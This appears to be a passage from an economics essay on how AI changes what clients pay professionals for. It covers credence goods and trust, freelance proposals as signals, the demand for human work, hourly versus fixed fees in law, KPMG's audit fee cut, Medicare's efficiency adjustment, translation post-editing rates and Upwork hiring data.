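In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving it. For example, a patient who has had a tooth filled may never know whether it needed filling. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) includes repairs and taxi rides among such services and explains that clients' lack of information leaves room for overtreatment and fraud.

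Trust can fill the gap, but it is awkward to sell. In *The Limits of Organization*, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a buyer can't inspect information before paying, because anyone who has inspected it already has it. The seller may also have reasons to distort it, and Arrow thought trust limits this distortion, rather than a better contract. But he wrote that if you have to buy trust, "you already have some doubts about what you've bought".

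Garicano, who quotes the remark, takes trust to mean expecting that the other party would lose its reputation by cheating and will still be around to bear that loss. By this definition, a client could believe that AI is better at tax law than their accountant and still trust the accountant more, because the accountant needs clients in the same town next year.

A lawyer can't charge an extra $50 for being honest, since a dishonest lawyer would charge it too. Trusted professionals benefit instead by keeping clients for years, perhaps at higher fees than a stranger could charge. But clients also stay because leaving is expensive. Garicano draws on Oliver Williamson's argument that anyone who has invested in a particular relationship can be exploited by the other side. For example, the AI company xAI could have built its Colossus data centre anywhere, but once it had spent billions on a site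 in Memphis, the city could demand concessions.

A business owner who has spent ten years explaining the firm to one accountant is in a similar but milder position. If a rival charges $200 a year less, but briefing them would take $1,000 worth of the owner's time, switching takes five years to pay off. AI that organises the records and briefs the new accountant could cut that to a few months. If the old accountant then had to lower the fee to keep the client, part of the original fee had reflected the difficulty of switching rather than trust.

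### Second opinions from AI

Cheap AI gives clients something to compare a professional's advice with. *Directional AI Advice* cites several studies in which experts behaved better once clients knew more, and argues that generative AI can inform patients on a large scale. AI could also lead more patients to consult a second professional.

Suppose dentists recommend a $1,000 treatment to 100 patients, 20 of whom don't need it. A second dentist, who is always right, charges $250 for an opinion. That opinion would save each patient an average of $200 in treatment, which is less than the fee, so nobody goes. Now suppose each patient first asks a free AI system, which flags 18 of the 20 unnecessary treatments and 8 of the 80 necessary ones. For those 26 patients, a second opinion would save an average of $692 in treatment, so they all go. The original dentists lose 18 treatments, and other dentists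 gain 26 consultations.

The increase in consultations might not last. If dentists responded by recommending unnecessary treatment to only 2 patients in 100, fewer than one in six of the recommendations the AI flagged would be unnecessary, and a second opinion would no longer be worth $250. But if patients then stopped checking, dishonest dentists would again have a reason to recommend unnecessary treatment.

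Experts can also recommend too little. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models clients who can reject one expert's recommendation and visit another. In the model, some clients reject honest advice, and some experts recommend a minor treatment for a serious problem. A dentist who expects AI to question every expensive treatment might likewise suggest a cheap one that won't work, to avoid losing the patient.

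*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) cites consumer reports that between 62 and 74 per cent of younger American adults use generative AI to manage their finances. These figures don't show whether they see financial advisers more or less often as a result. Some AI systems are also not an independent check, because banks and insurers offer their own, and the paper notes that conversational AI may steer customers' choices as well as guide them.

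### What cover letters were worth

Clients who can't judge a professional's ability often look for signs of it, such as visible effort. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a costly signal can work. Suppose a tailored application improves a freelancer's chance of winning a job enough to be worth $1. Writing it takes an able freelancer 50 cents' worth of time, but takes a weaker one $2 worth because they struggle to understand the job. Only the able freelancer writes one, so the employer can use it to identify the able freelancer even if the prose itself doesn't matter. If AI can write the application for a cent, both freelancers send one and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

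In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off jobs. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were advertised between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application consisted of a price and a short proposal, much like a cover letter. Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of just under a minute and a half reading the advert and writing the proposal.

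Galdin and Silbert had a language model score freelancers' proposals from 0 to 18. Tailoring counted most, including whether the freelancer had read the details and understood how complex the job was. A near-copy of the freelancer's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. The rest of the score covered qualities that a freelancer could reuse in every application, such as clear English and a professional tone. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between opening the advert and applying.

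They then estimated how much the score affected the chance of being hired, controlling for price, reputation, country and how quickly the freelancer responded. They included only applications the employer had probably looked at.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
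| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result per extra point of proposal score | +1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

"Better" in the table means a score one standard deviation higher. Scores were more spread out in 2024, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the effect of a single point on hiring fell by almost two-thirds.

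Employers had valued the proposals as evidence, not as pieces of writing. Before ChatGPT, they would pay more for a freelancer whose proposal was tailored to the job, but Galdin and Silbert found no statistically significant premium for qualities that could be reused in other proposals. After the website introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average, more than twice the old average. Yet the hiring rate in 2024 was about the same at every score. If employers had wanted good proposals for their own sake, the freelancers with higher scores should have been hired more often.

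Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, and those who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job with five stars. Effort still predicted good results in 2024, but employers could no longer see it in the text. Among proposals written with the AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

Galdin and Silbert estimated who loses when proposals stop being informative. They built a model in which able freelancers find it easier to write a good proposal, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, and then removed the proposals. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they did badly when employers had little except price to judge by. Average pay fell by 5 per cent. Employers were about as well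 off as before, because lower prices made up for weaker hires.

This is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight and could look for other evidence. They seem to have turned to reputation, which had a much larger effect on hiring than before. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of cover letters on the same website, also found that employers relied more on freelancers' past work on the site, but found no evidence of a change in wages or overall matching rates.

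That result can be reconciled with the simulation, at least for hiring. The share of jobs filled in the simulation fell by only 1.5 per cent, so employers can fill nearly as many jobs as before while choosing less able people. Reputation may also be a poor replacement for proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers can see explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability, and newcomers have no record.

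Professionals' documents can work in the same way as these proposals. A client who received a 40-page report could once infer that somebody had spent days on the problem. If AI can produce such a report in minutes, the report is no longer evidence of that work, so clients may pay less for it even if they value the contents as much as before.

### Paying for a person

The employers on Freelancer.com cared about effort because it predicted results. Buyers of art may also care about effort for its own sake. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same paintings less when told that AI had made them. This happened even in a study whose participants said they couldn't tell the works apart. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work, its connection with its maker, and the experience of a human mind. *Struggle Premium* (2026) calls this preference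 the "struggle premium" and describes it as persisting even when AI matches the quality of human art.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas bases a forecast for whole economies on preferences like these. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now, because people spent a smaller share of their income on food as they got richer. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

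If AI makes standard goods cheap, people will have more money left for the things they buy more of as they get richer. Imas expects much of it to go to what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a person's involvement. His examples include teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and live performance. In 2022, the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas allows that workers' total share of income may still fall.

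He opens with Starbucks, which reversed its automation plans and hired more baristas per shop after deciding it had gone too far. The chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups with keeping customers in the cafés, but also credited ceramic cups and better seats, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of human contact.

### The value of having what others can't

Demand for human work could level off once people have enough of it. Imas thinks this will take a long time, because people want some things more when others can't have them, and that desire is hard to satisfy. In the simplest version of the model in Imas and Madarász (2023), *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, the value of a good to person $i$, when person $j$ can't have it, is

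$$v_i + \alpha \max(v_j - v_i,\ 0)$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are what the good would be worth to each of them for its own sake, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the desire for superiority. If a print is worth $10 to Maria and $16 to someone who can't buy it, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, Maria would pay $13. If it is worth only $8 to the other person, she would pay $10.

They tested the model in four experiments, using a T-shirt made for the research and a print of a painting by one of them.

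| Participants | Good | What the researchers changed | Effect on bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | T-shirt | Some people, chosen at random, lost the chance to buy | Median rose from $2.50 to $5 |
| 274 | T-shirt, sold by auction | Some people, chosen at random, couldn't bid | Average rose by $0.78 |
| 446 | Art print | The number of others who might lose the chance to buy rose from one to three | Average rose by $0.68 if the others wanted it at least as much |
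| 100 | Art print | Forty people would lose the chance to buy | Median rose from $4 to $6 |

In the experiment with 446 people, exclusion had no significant effect on bids when participants knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did. This result supports the model over the simpler idea that people treat scarcity as a sign of quality. Imas writes in his essay that willingness to pay roughly doubled, which is true of the median in the smaller T-shirt experiment. In the experiment with 100 people, it rose by half.

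In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas asked people to bid for art prints and varied how much AI involvement the descriptions mentioned. People valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-generated print only 21 per cent more. Imas attributes the difference to people thinking of anything made by AI as reproducible, however few copies exist. The essay doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise the two percentages are.

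The result covers only the premium for exclusivity, which is part of the difference in price between human and AI work. It is more relevant to painters and tailors than to most professionals. An hour with a doctor is exclusive, because nobody else can use it, but few patients want it for that reason. Imas extends his argument to nurses and teachers because their attention and warmth are part of the service. That is plausible, but experiments with prints and T-shirts don't test it.

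### What people do with their own money

People often express a stronger preference for human work than they show when they pay. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) compared stated preferences with payment in an experiment with 654 people and real incentives. Abel and Johnson concluded that although consumers may believe human labour has intrinsic value, many "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are" (quoted in Porter, 2025, *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*).

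Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a marketplace for creative goods in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports that AI images increased sales on a popular image platform but displaced human creators. A company that needs a picture for a brochure probably doesn't care who made it. So even if art collectors prefer human work, their preference may protect few illustrators.

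There is less evidence on advice and emotional support. *Beauty Is Human* cites earlier findings that people resist algorithms for tasks they consider subjective, welcome algorithmic advice in some fields, and quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. The last finding may not hold for credence goods, because clients rarely find out about the mistake. The large number of young Americans who use AI for their finances suggests that any reluctance is weak when AI is cheap and convenient. Researchers could test whether people still prefer humans after using AI by offering people who regularly use both a choice between them at realistic prices.

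### What organisations need

In a comment on Imas's essay, the economist Philip Trammell objected to using today's rich as a guide to how everyone will spend. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero. Trammell attributes this to inventors, who kept creating other things to buy. If AI speeds up invention, new products could absorb the money that Imas expects to go to people.

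Imas responds to Trammell's broader argument partly by pointing out that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But until recently, parents who wanted their children taught had to hire a person, so their past spending doesn't show how much extra they would pay for a human teacher.

Garicano accepts that spending will shift towards human services but thinks this leaves out most office workers, who are neither artisans nor carers. He expects much of the surviving work to be in jobs that are hard to split up, and in settling conflicts within organisations. When a company's engineers want more computing power and its marketing department wants more advertising, somebody has to decide who loses. He says these organisational needs will support more work than customers' wish for human contact, but he gives no estimate of either.

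His explanation fits many office jobs better. An insurance customer never meets the manager who settles disputes between the claims and sales departments, so the customer's preference for human contact can't explain that manager's salary. Both explanations could apply to a hospice nurse's pay, because families may want a person at the bedside and the hospice needs someone who can make decisions during the night.

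## Fees when the hours fall

Lawyers, accountants, doctors and translators charge by the hour, by the job, by the result or by the word. When AI speeds up their work, the method of charging determines who benefits at first. Competition and bargaining can then change the price.

### What each kind of fee sells

An hourly fee pays for the professional's time. A fixed fee pays for a defined piece of work, such as a contract or an audit, however long it takes. An outcome-based fee pays for a result. For example, a lawyer might take a share of what the client recovers in court and get nothing if the client loses.

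Suppose a law firm spends 40 hours on a matter and charges $300 an hour, so the bill is $12,000. A second firm charges a fixed $12,000 for the same matter. A third charges 20 per cent of the $100,000 claim, but only if it succeeds. The chance of success is 60 per cent, so the third firm's fee also averages $12,000. AI then cuts the work to 25 hours.

| Fee | Bill before AI | Bill with AI | Revenue per hour with AI |
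|---|---|---|---|
| $300 an hour | $12,000 | $7,500 | $300 |
| Fixed | $12,000 | $12,000 | $480 |
| Share of the claim (average) | $12,000 | $12,000 | $480 |

If AI also raised the chance of winning to 65 per cent, the average outcome-based fee would rise to $13,000, or $520 an hour. The other two fees would stay the same.

The type of fee also determines who bears the risk of extra hours. If the matter unexpectedly took 60 hours without AI, a client paying by the hour would owe $18,000, while a firm on a fixed fee would earn only $200 an hour. Part of a fixed fee therefore pays for protection against overruns. If AI makes hours more predictable, that protection is worth less.

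Clients who pay by the hour don't necessarily want hours. Both sides can count time, which fits Alarie's description of the billable hour as a stand-in. If the bill fell from $12,000 to $7,500, that wouldn't prove clients had been paying for the lawyer's time rather than the result, because any client would rather pay less for the same result.

The effect on the firm depends on what it does with the 15 hours saved. If other clients will pay $300 an hour for that time, a firm that bills by the hour still takes in $12,000 for 40 hours of work. If it has no other work, it loses $4,500 by using AI, which is a good reason not to use AI. A firm with fixed fees and plenty of similar matters would take in $19,200 for the same 40 hours.

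### Who keeps the saving

Suppose each hour costs the firm $180 in salary and overheads, and AI costs $500 per matter. Before AI, the matter cost the firm $7,200 and made a profit of $4,800. With AI it costs $5,000, which is $2,200 less. But at the old hourly rate the bill falls by $4,500, so the client saves more than the firm does, and the firm's profit drops to $2,500. To make $4,800 again, the firm would have to charge $9,800, or $392 an hour. A firm can therefore still bill by the hour and keep much of the gain, as long as clients accept the higher rate.

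Whether they accept it depends first on competition. If no other firm has the AI, rivals still quote $12,000 and this firm can charge just under that. Once rivals have the same AI and keep their rate at $300, they will quote $7,500. A firm short of work might go lower, since anything above $5,000 covers its costs.

Clients who find it hard to leave have less bargaining power. If briefing a new firm would take $2,000 worth of the client's time and a rival charges $7,500, the current firm can charge up to $9,500 before the client gains by switching.

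The client also has to know that the work has become cheaper. An itemised hourly bill shows that the matter took 25 hours, but a fixed fee hides this. In *If AI Cut the Hours, What Are Clients Actually Paying For?*, De la Fe (2026) argues that accountants should pass on cost savings openly and disclose what they use AI for. Disclosure gives clients a reason to ask for a discount, so an accountant with little competition may prefer to say nothing.

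Even then, clients who can't judge the work may be wary of a cheap quote, which could let the firm keep its price at $12,000.

### Record profits and hourly bills in law

Large American law firms have so far kept both the billable hour and their profits. *The scrambled competitive map*, a June 2026 essay by Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, cites a Thomson Reuters and Georgetown University report which found that 90 per cent of legal spending still goes to work billed by the hour. Profits per lawyer at the 100 highest-earning firms are up nearly 54 per cent since 2019.

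AI can't explain most of that growth, because the period begins more than three years before ChatGPT. The figures also don't show how many hours a typical matter takes. If AI cut the hours on every matter by 10 per cent and firms raised their rates by 12 per cent, clients would pay almost the same as before, and hourly billing would appear unaffected.

Roberts and Wilkins contrast these figures with a 2025 survey of corporate legal departments by the consulting firm Harbor. Of those departments, 65 per cent had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years, and 85 per cent had staff or committees dedicated to AI. The share expecting to spend more on outside lawyers had fallen from 58 to 37 per cent.

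The two sets of figures may describe different work. Suppose a firm sells 100 hours of routine work at $300 an hour and 100 hours of difficult work at $600, an average of $450. If clients take half the routine work in-house, the firm's average rate rises to $500, although it hasn't raised its prices. Its profit per lawyer could also rise if it let go the lawyers who had done that work. As with the travel agents, a business can shrink while the average for its remaining work rises.

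A legal department with its own AI also has a much better idea of what the work should cost. Suppose it could handle the 25-hour matter itself for $4,500. If it still pays an outside firm $7,500, the department values the firm's involvement at least $3,000 more than doing the work in-house. That is evidence of what the buyer wants, although it doesn't show which part of the service the extra $3,000 is for.

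Some firms are trying to keep rivals from copying their AI. According to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Kirkland & Ellis, the world's highest-grossing law firm, is reportedly spending around $500 million over several years on AI that it will own outright. It has 180 technologists learning how 250 of its lawyers work. If the system is better than what other firms can license, Kirkland could keep more of the saving, because competitors' quotes would fall more slowly. Kirkland is also raising its rates, so its clients don't seem able to get much of a discount yet.

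The American Bar Association's model rules also limit competition by barring anyone but lawyers from owning or controlling a law firm, which makes it harder for a software company to set up a cheap rival. The barrier is not complete, since a software company bought a regulated law firm while Roberts and Wilkins were revising their essay.

### KPMG's own audit

KPMG sells audits, so it was an unusually well-informed buyer when it paid for its own in 2025. Its umbrella organisation, KPMG International, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on the savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor if it didn't get a significant cut, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*. The fee fell 14 per cent, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025. KPMG probably paid in sterling, so the cut in pounds may have been somewhat different.

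A former audit partner led the talks for KPMG. Few clients know as well as KPMG what auditors do and which parts of the work AI can speed up. KPMG couldn't go without an audit, because its accounts need an auditor's signature, but it could credibly threaten to switch auditors.

Grant Thornton declined to discuss the negotiation. On pricing in general, it said that "high‑quality audits rely heavily on expert human judgment", that its fees reflect the cost of both its people and their technology, and that pricing models may change as those costs change. By defending its fees on the basis of cost, the firm concedes a good deal to KPMG, because if fees follow costs, an audit that needs fewer hours should cost less unless the cost of the technology uses up the saving.

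In its public statement, KPMG sounded much more like a seller. It said that AI can create efficiencies but that developing and running it can add costs, and that AI would probably affect audits most by improving their quality.

KPMG had other arguments for the 14 per cent cut besides AI. It said that its books weren't especially complicated and that Grant Thornton, after several years, knew them well enough to work faster. Even if AI was the main argument, the cut doesn't measure what AI saved. Suppose the 2024 audit cost Grant Thornton $330,000, leaving a profit of $86,000. If AI and experience reduced the cost by $59,000, the new fee of $357,000 would leave the same profit. If they didn't reduce it at all, the same fee would leave a profit of $27,000, which Grant Thornton might still prefer to losing the client.

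The cut is also very weak evidence of how much KPMG valued the audit. KPMG argued that the same audit had become cheaper to produce. It didn't ask for a smaller audit or claim to need the audit less.

Most companies haven't won a similar reduction. A survey by Ideagen Audit Analytics, also reported by The Irish Times, found that average audit fees had risen in the previous year in every European country but one. Fees might have risen faster without AI, or auditors may not be passing the savings on to clients who know less than KPMG does. Comparing fees with the hours auditors record on each audit would help separate these explanations.

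### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

Medicare sets its prices by rule instead of negotiating them with each doctor. It pays a fixed fee per service, but it bases the fee on the resources a service typically uses, as the government explains in CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the agency that runs Medicare. Leaving out regional adjustments, the payment is

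$$P = F\,(W + E + M)$$

where $W$ is the number of units for the doctor's work, $E$ the units for the costs of running a practice, $M$ the units for malpractice insurance, and $F$ a dollar amount called the conversion factor. The work units depend partly on how long the service takes. A doctor who becomes faster therefore keeps the gain, as with any fixed fee, but only until CMS revises the units.

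In 2026 CMS made a general revision of this kind, cutting the work units by 2.5 per cent for about 7,700 services that doctors don't bill by time, such as operations, scans and diagnostic tests (Davis, 2025, *A Halloween “treat”*). CMS reasoned that such services get faster as they become more common, doctors gain experience and technology improves, and that the old values didn't reflect this. It warned that the distortions would grow "as digital tools and automation accelerate efficiency gains in some specialties" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment*).

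The agency also distrusted the data it had used to estimate how long services take, which came from surveys by a committee of the American Medical Association (AMA). The American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2026 MPFS Final Rule* reports that CMS was worried about low response rates, possible bias and how rarely the committee reviewed most services.

CMS exempted office visits, psychotherapy and other services billed by time. When a doctor bills for a half-hour conversation, a faster computer doesn't shorten it. CMS also thought Medicare had long paid too much for some procedures and too little for time-intensive care, according to Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation*.

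CMS arrived at the 2.5 per cent by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index. The index tracks the costs of running a medical practice, but its productivity figure comes from the economy as a whole. The cut is therefore not based on any measurement of AI. More recent data would have given 3.6 per cent, but CMS chose the lower figure to be cautious. It plans to recalculate the adjustment every three years, next in 2029. Four cuts of 2.5 per cent would reduce the work units by nearly 10 per cent.

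A uniform cut suits almost no individual service. If AI lets a radiologist read a scan in eight minutes instead of ten, the radiologist still earns about 22 per cent more per minute for the work after a 2.5 per cent cut, so Medicare recovers only a small part of the gain. A surgeon whose operation takes as long as before also loses 2.5 per cent, despite no gain in efficiency. CMS acknowledged that technology may affect services differently and said it would welcome data.

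Physicians' groups raised similar objections. In its *2026 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2025), the American Medical Association questions whether an economy-wide productivity figure suits medicine. In a letter to Congress, 34 medical organisations argued that experienced doctors may work faster but also take the hardest cases, and that a service's value should reflect its difficulty as well as its length. This argument supports reviewing services one at a time more strongly than it supports keeping the old values.

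Doctors were divided because Medicare took back an assumed saving from some of them and passed much of it to others. The law requires changes in units to leave total spending roughly level, so CMS raised the conversion factor slightly to offset the cuts. *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Provides Favorable Changes for Primary Care Physicians* (2025), from the American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, welcomed much of the rule, but not the efficiency adjustment as it stood. Healthcare Dive described the cut as narrowing the gap between specialists and primary care and curbing a powerful physician association's influence over rates.

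### The 2027 rule

The rule for 2027 that CMS completed in November 2026 lowers payment rates for most physicians by 2.31 per cent. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) attributes most of the fall to the end of a temporary 2.5 per cent increase that Congress granted for 2026. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) gives the new conversion factor as $32.63.

A hypothetical procedure and office visit show how the changes combine. Each was worth four units in 2025, including two for the doctor's work. In 2026, the procedure loses 2.5 per cent of its work units. Nothing else about either service changes.

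| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion factor | $32.3465 | $33.4009 | $32.63 |
| Payment for the procedure | $129.39 | $131.93 | $128.89 |
| Payment for the visit | $129.39 | $133.60 | $130.52 |

The efficiency adjustment accounts for the difference of about 1.2 per cent between the procedure and the visit. This is close to the AMA's estimate of 1 per cent off total payments for most specialties. The procedure's fee still rose in 2026, and the larger fall in 2027 comes from a decision by Congress. Neither change shows what AI has done to the value of medical work.

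Medicare's prices can also move in the opposite direction to radiologists' pay. CMS expected the 2026 rule as a whole to lower its payments for radiology by 2 per cent, just after a year in which radiologists' average income rose by about 9 per cent. Hospitals that are short of radiologists have to pay the market salary, regardless of what Medicare pays for a scan.

CMS also announced that, under the 2027 rule, Medicare will pay 20 per cent less for the cheaper service when a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day. If the visit costs $90 and the procedure $120, the total falls from $210 to $192. The 50 per cent cut that CMS originally proposed would have reduced it to $165. CMS argued that the two fees partly pay for the same work. The American Medical Association replies in its *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule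 Summary* (2026) that the procedures most affected already have values that exclude the work of the visit.

If a doctor learns something in the visit that makes the procedure quicker, there is no single correct way to split the total between the visit and the procedure, as with the contract that needed both a draft and advice. Cutting the lower fee is at least an easy rule to apply.

In July, CMS also proposed paying separately for ten kinds of software analysis of laboratory tests, with Medicare's regional contractors setting the prices. Separate prices for the software's analysis and the doctor's work would help anyone trying to value the doctor's remaining duties. But officials would still set these prices, and patients would have no say in them.

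### Prices for a single document

Some sellers do charge by the task. Garfield AI, a law firm in England that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts, sells documents one at a time instead of charging for a lawyer's hours. A regulated firm is also responsible for what it sends out, so its price covers some accountability as well as the drafting.

Suppose such a firm charges $10 for a letter demanding payment, and a traditional lawyer charges $150. As with the AI summaries of contracts, the lower price doesn't make the letter worth less to a client.

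The low price brings in new customers. If the letter has a 40 per cent chance of getting the money, it is worth $40 to a business owed $100. That business would never have paid a lawyer $150 for it, but it will pay $10. Sales of such letters could grow quickly without taking much work from traditional lawyers. We would need to know what the customers did before to find out how much work lawyers lose.

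### What translators charge for checking

Translation comes closest to having a market price for a duty that remains when AI does the visible part of the job. Clients can use a machine translation as it is, pay a translator to check and correct it (called post-editing), or pay for a full human translation. Translators often charge by the word for both post-editing and full translation, so clients can compare the prices directly.

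Suppose a manufacturer needs a 10,000-word manual in German. A machine translation costs $10, a checked machine translation costs $700 and a full human translation costs $1,500. If the manufacturer understands the choice and buys the checked version, the check is worth at least $690 to it, and having a person translate from the start is worth at most another $800. A publisher might choose the full human translation for a novel at the same prices, which would show that the human drafting was worth at least $800 to it. As with the AI-drafted will, we can learn much more about buyers from these choices than from KPMG's discount or Medicare's rule.

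The price of checking is still only a lower limit on its value. If the unchecked manual has a 5 per cent chance of containing a mistake that would cost the manufacturer $50,000, and the translator would always catch it, the check is worth $2,500 to the manufacturer, which pays $700 because other translators would do it for about that much.

A lower rate per word doesn't necessarily mean lower pay per hour. Suppose a translator gets 12 cents a word for full translation and 5 cents a word for checking. At 400 words an hour, full translation pays $48 an hour.

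| Words checked per hour | Hourly earnings | Compared with full translation |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | $30 | 38% less |
| 960 | $48 | The same |
| 1,200 | $60 | 25% more |

A translator might check 1,200 words an hour when the text is simple and the machine translation is good, but fixing a bad one could take nearly as long as translating from scratch. The translator bears that risk if the agency sets the rate before anyone has seen the machine's output. An hourly fee for checking would move the risk to the agency, but a translator with few other clients may not be able to insist on one.

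Agencies can also set the checking rate as a fraction of the full rate. If an agency pays half its full rate for checking and then cuts the full rate from 12 cents to 10, the checking rate falls from 6 cents to 5, even if checking is just as difficult and clients want it just as much. To learn what clients think checking is worth, a researcher would do better to look at how many stop buying it when its price goes up.

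## Hiring and the work still bought from people

Fee data cover only work that clients still buy. A manufacturer that prints a machine translation unchecked pays no translator, so it doesn't appear in figures on what translators charge. Hiring data can fill part of this gap, because they show what people are still paid to do once clients and employers have their own AI.

### What clients still ask freelancers to do

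*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, published by OpenAI and Upwork in November 2026, compares what people use ChatGPT for with the work clients request on Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers. A language model sorted 36,896 conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts into Upwork's categories of work. Content writing, such as blog posts and product descriptions, made up 14.5 per cent of the conversations but about 1.3 per cent of Upwork's job posts. Video and animation made up about 1 per cent of the conversations and about 10 per cent of the job posts.

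For each of 63 categories, the study divided the category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. A high ratio means the work was more common in ChatGPT use than it had been in Upwork posts. The study then checked whether the category's share of Upwork posts had risen or fallen by late 2025.

| ChatGPT use and change in share of Upwork posts | Categories |
|---|---|
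| Heavier use and a lost share, or lighter use and a gain | 43 |
| Heavier use and a gain | 6 |
| Lighter use and a lost share | 14 |

If each category had had an even chance of being in the first row, about 32 would have been there, so 43 is more than chance would usually produce. Random swings in the 2023 figures are also unlikely to explain the pattern, because a category with an unusually busy start to 2023 would have a low ratio and then lose share as it returned to normal. The opposite happened in most categories.

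Content writing is the clearest case. Between early 2023 and early 2025, job posts for it fell more than twice as fast as Upwork's job posts overall. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that demand for writing, translation and similar skills fell by 20 to 50 per cent in online labour markets. People also seem to use ChatGPT for work outside their own field. In an earlier OpenAI report, 43.5 per cent of the work messages that could be matched to an occupation's tasks involved an occupation other than the user's.

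Total posts on Upwork fell over those two years, so a category could gain share and still lose work. For example, if total posts fell by 20 per cent and a category's share rose from 5 to 5.5 per cent, it would have 12 per cent fewer posts.

Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the share for corporate and contract law rose by 0.49 percentage points and the share for international and immigration law rose by 0.41, while the share for accounting and bookkeeping fell by 0.16. Clients may be drafting contracts with AI and hiring lawyers to check them, or they may have more legal problems than before. The shares don't show whether clients wanted drafting, advice or someone to hold accountable.

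### Larger projects at almost the same hourly rate

The study also examines AI-related posts, which it defines as those where the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants someone to improve AI output. Fixed-price AI-related projects had budgets about 52 per cent higher than other fixed-price projects posted in the same category and month.

A higher budget could mean a higher hourly rate or more hours of work. On projects billed by the hour, where the two can be separated, clients offered only about 1.5 per cent more per hour for AI-related work, but the freelancers they hired worked 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. If an ordinary project takes 100 hours at $50, it costs $5,000. The AI-related equivalent would take 141 hours at $50.75 and cost about $7,156, or 43 per cent more. Nearly all of the difference comes from the extra hours. The hourly rate would have to rise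 from $50 to $76 to explain a 52 per cent higher budget on its own.

This suggests that clients are buying larger projects rather than paying more for the same labour. The comparison is indirect, because clients who set a fixed budget may differ from those who pay by the hour. A bigger budget also does not necessarily mean better pay, because when AI speeds up the work and the hourly rate stays the same, the client gets most of the benefit.

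The AI-related projects are larger but contain only slightly more tasks. Their posts averaged 3.35 tasks and other posts 3.19, a difference of 5 per cent. The study suggests that clients may instead be exploring more alternatives and spending longer on refinement, or giving one freelancer responsibility for a more complex project.

Clients also combine tasks in new ways. In the study, a pair of tasks counts as uncommon if fewer than 200 posts had asked for both before generative AI. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4 per cent of the pairs in the average AI-related post and 2.4 per cent in other posts. In 98.6 per cent of the uncommon pairs in AI-related posts, each task had appeared in at least 200 earlier posts, so clients were mostly joining familiar tasks. Theories of job boundaries predict this kind of rebundling. But over half of the uncommon pairs joined an AI task to a traditional one, such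 as generating a video with AI and editing it, and clients had little reason to request such pairs before the AI tools existed.

These findings are descriptive. The ChatGPT users and the Upwork clients are different people, so the study can't track anyone who stopped hiring a writer and used ChatGPT instead. The rates are what clients offered, which may differ from what they paid. Large projects may also have longer adverts, which are more likely to mention an AI tool. Three of the six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork, and both companies benefit if businesses believe that AI creates bigger projects for freelancers. This is a reason to repeat the study on another website, although the figures for content writing don't make either company look good.

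### Freelancers who change what they sell

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that employment and earnings fell among freelancers in the categories most exposed to generative AI. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2026) found that more exposed freelancers shifted away from their previous fields and bid for higher-value contracts. Knowledge that was useful only in the old field could hold them back.

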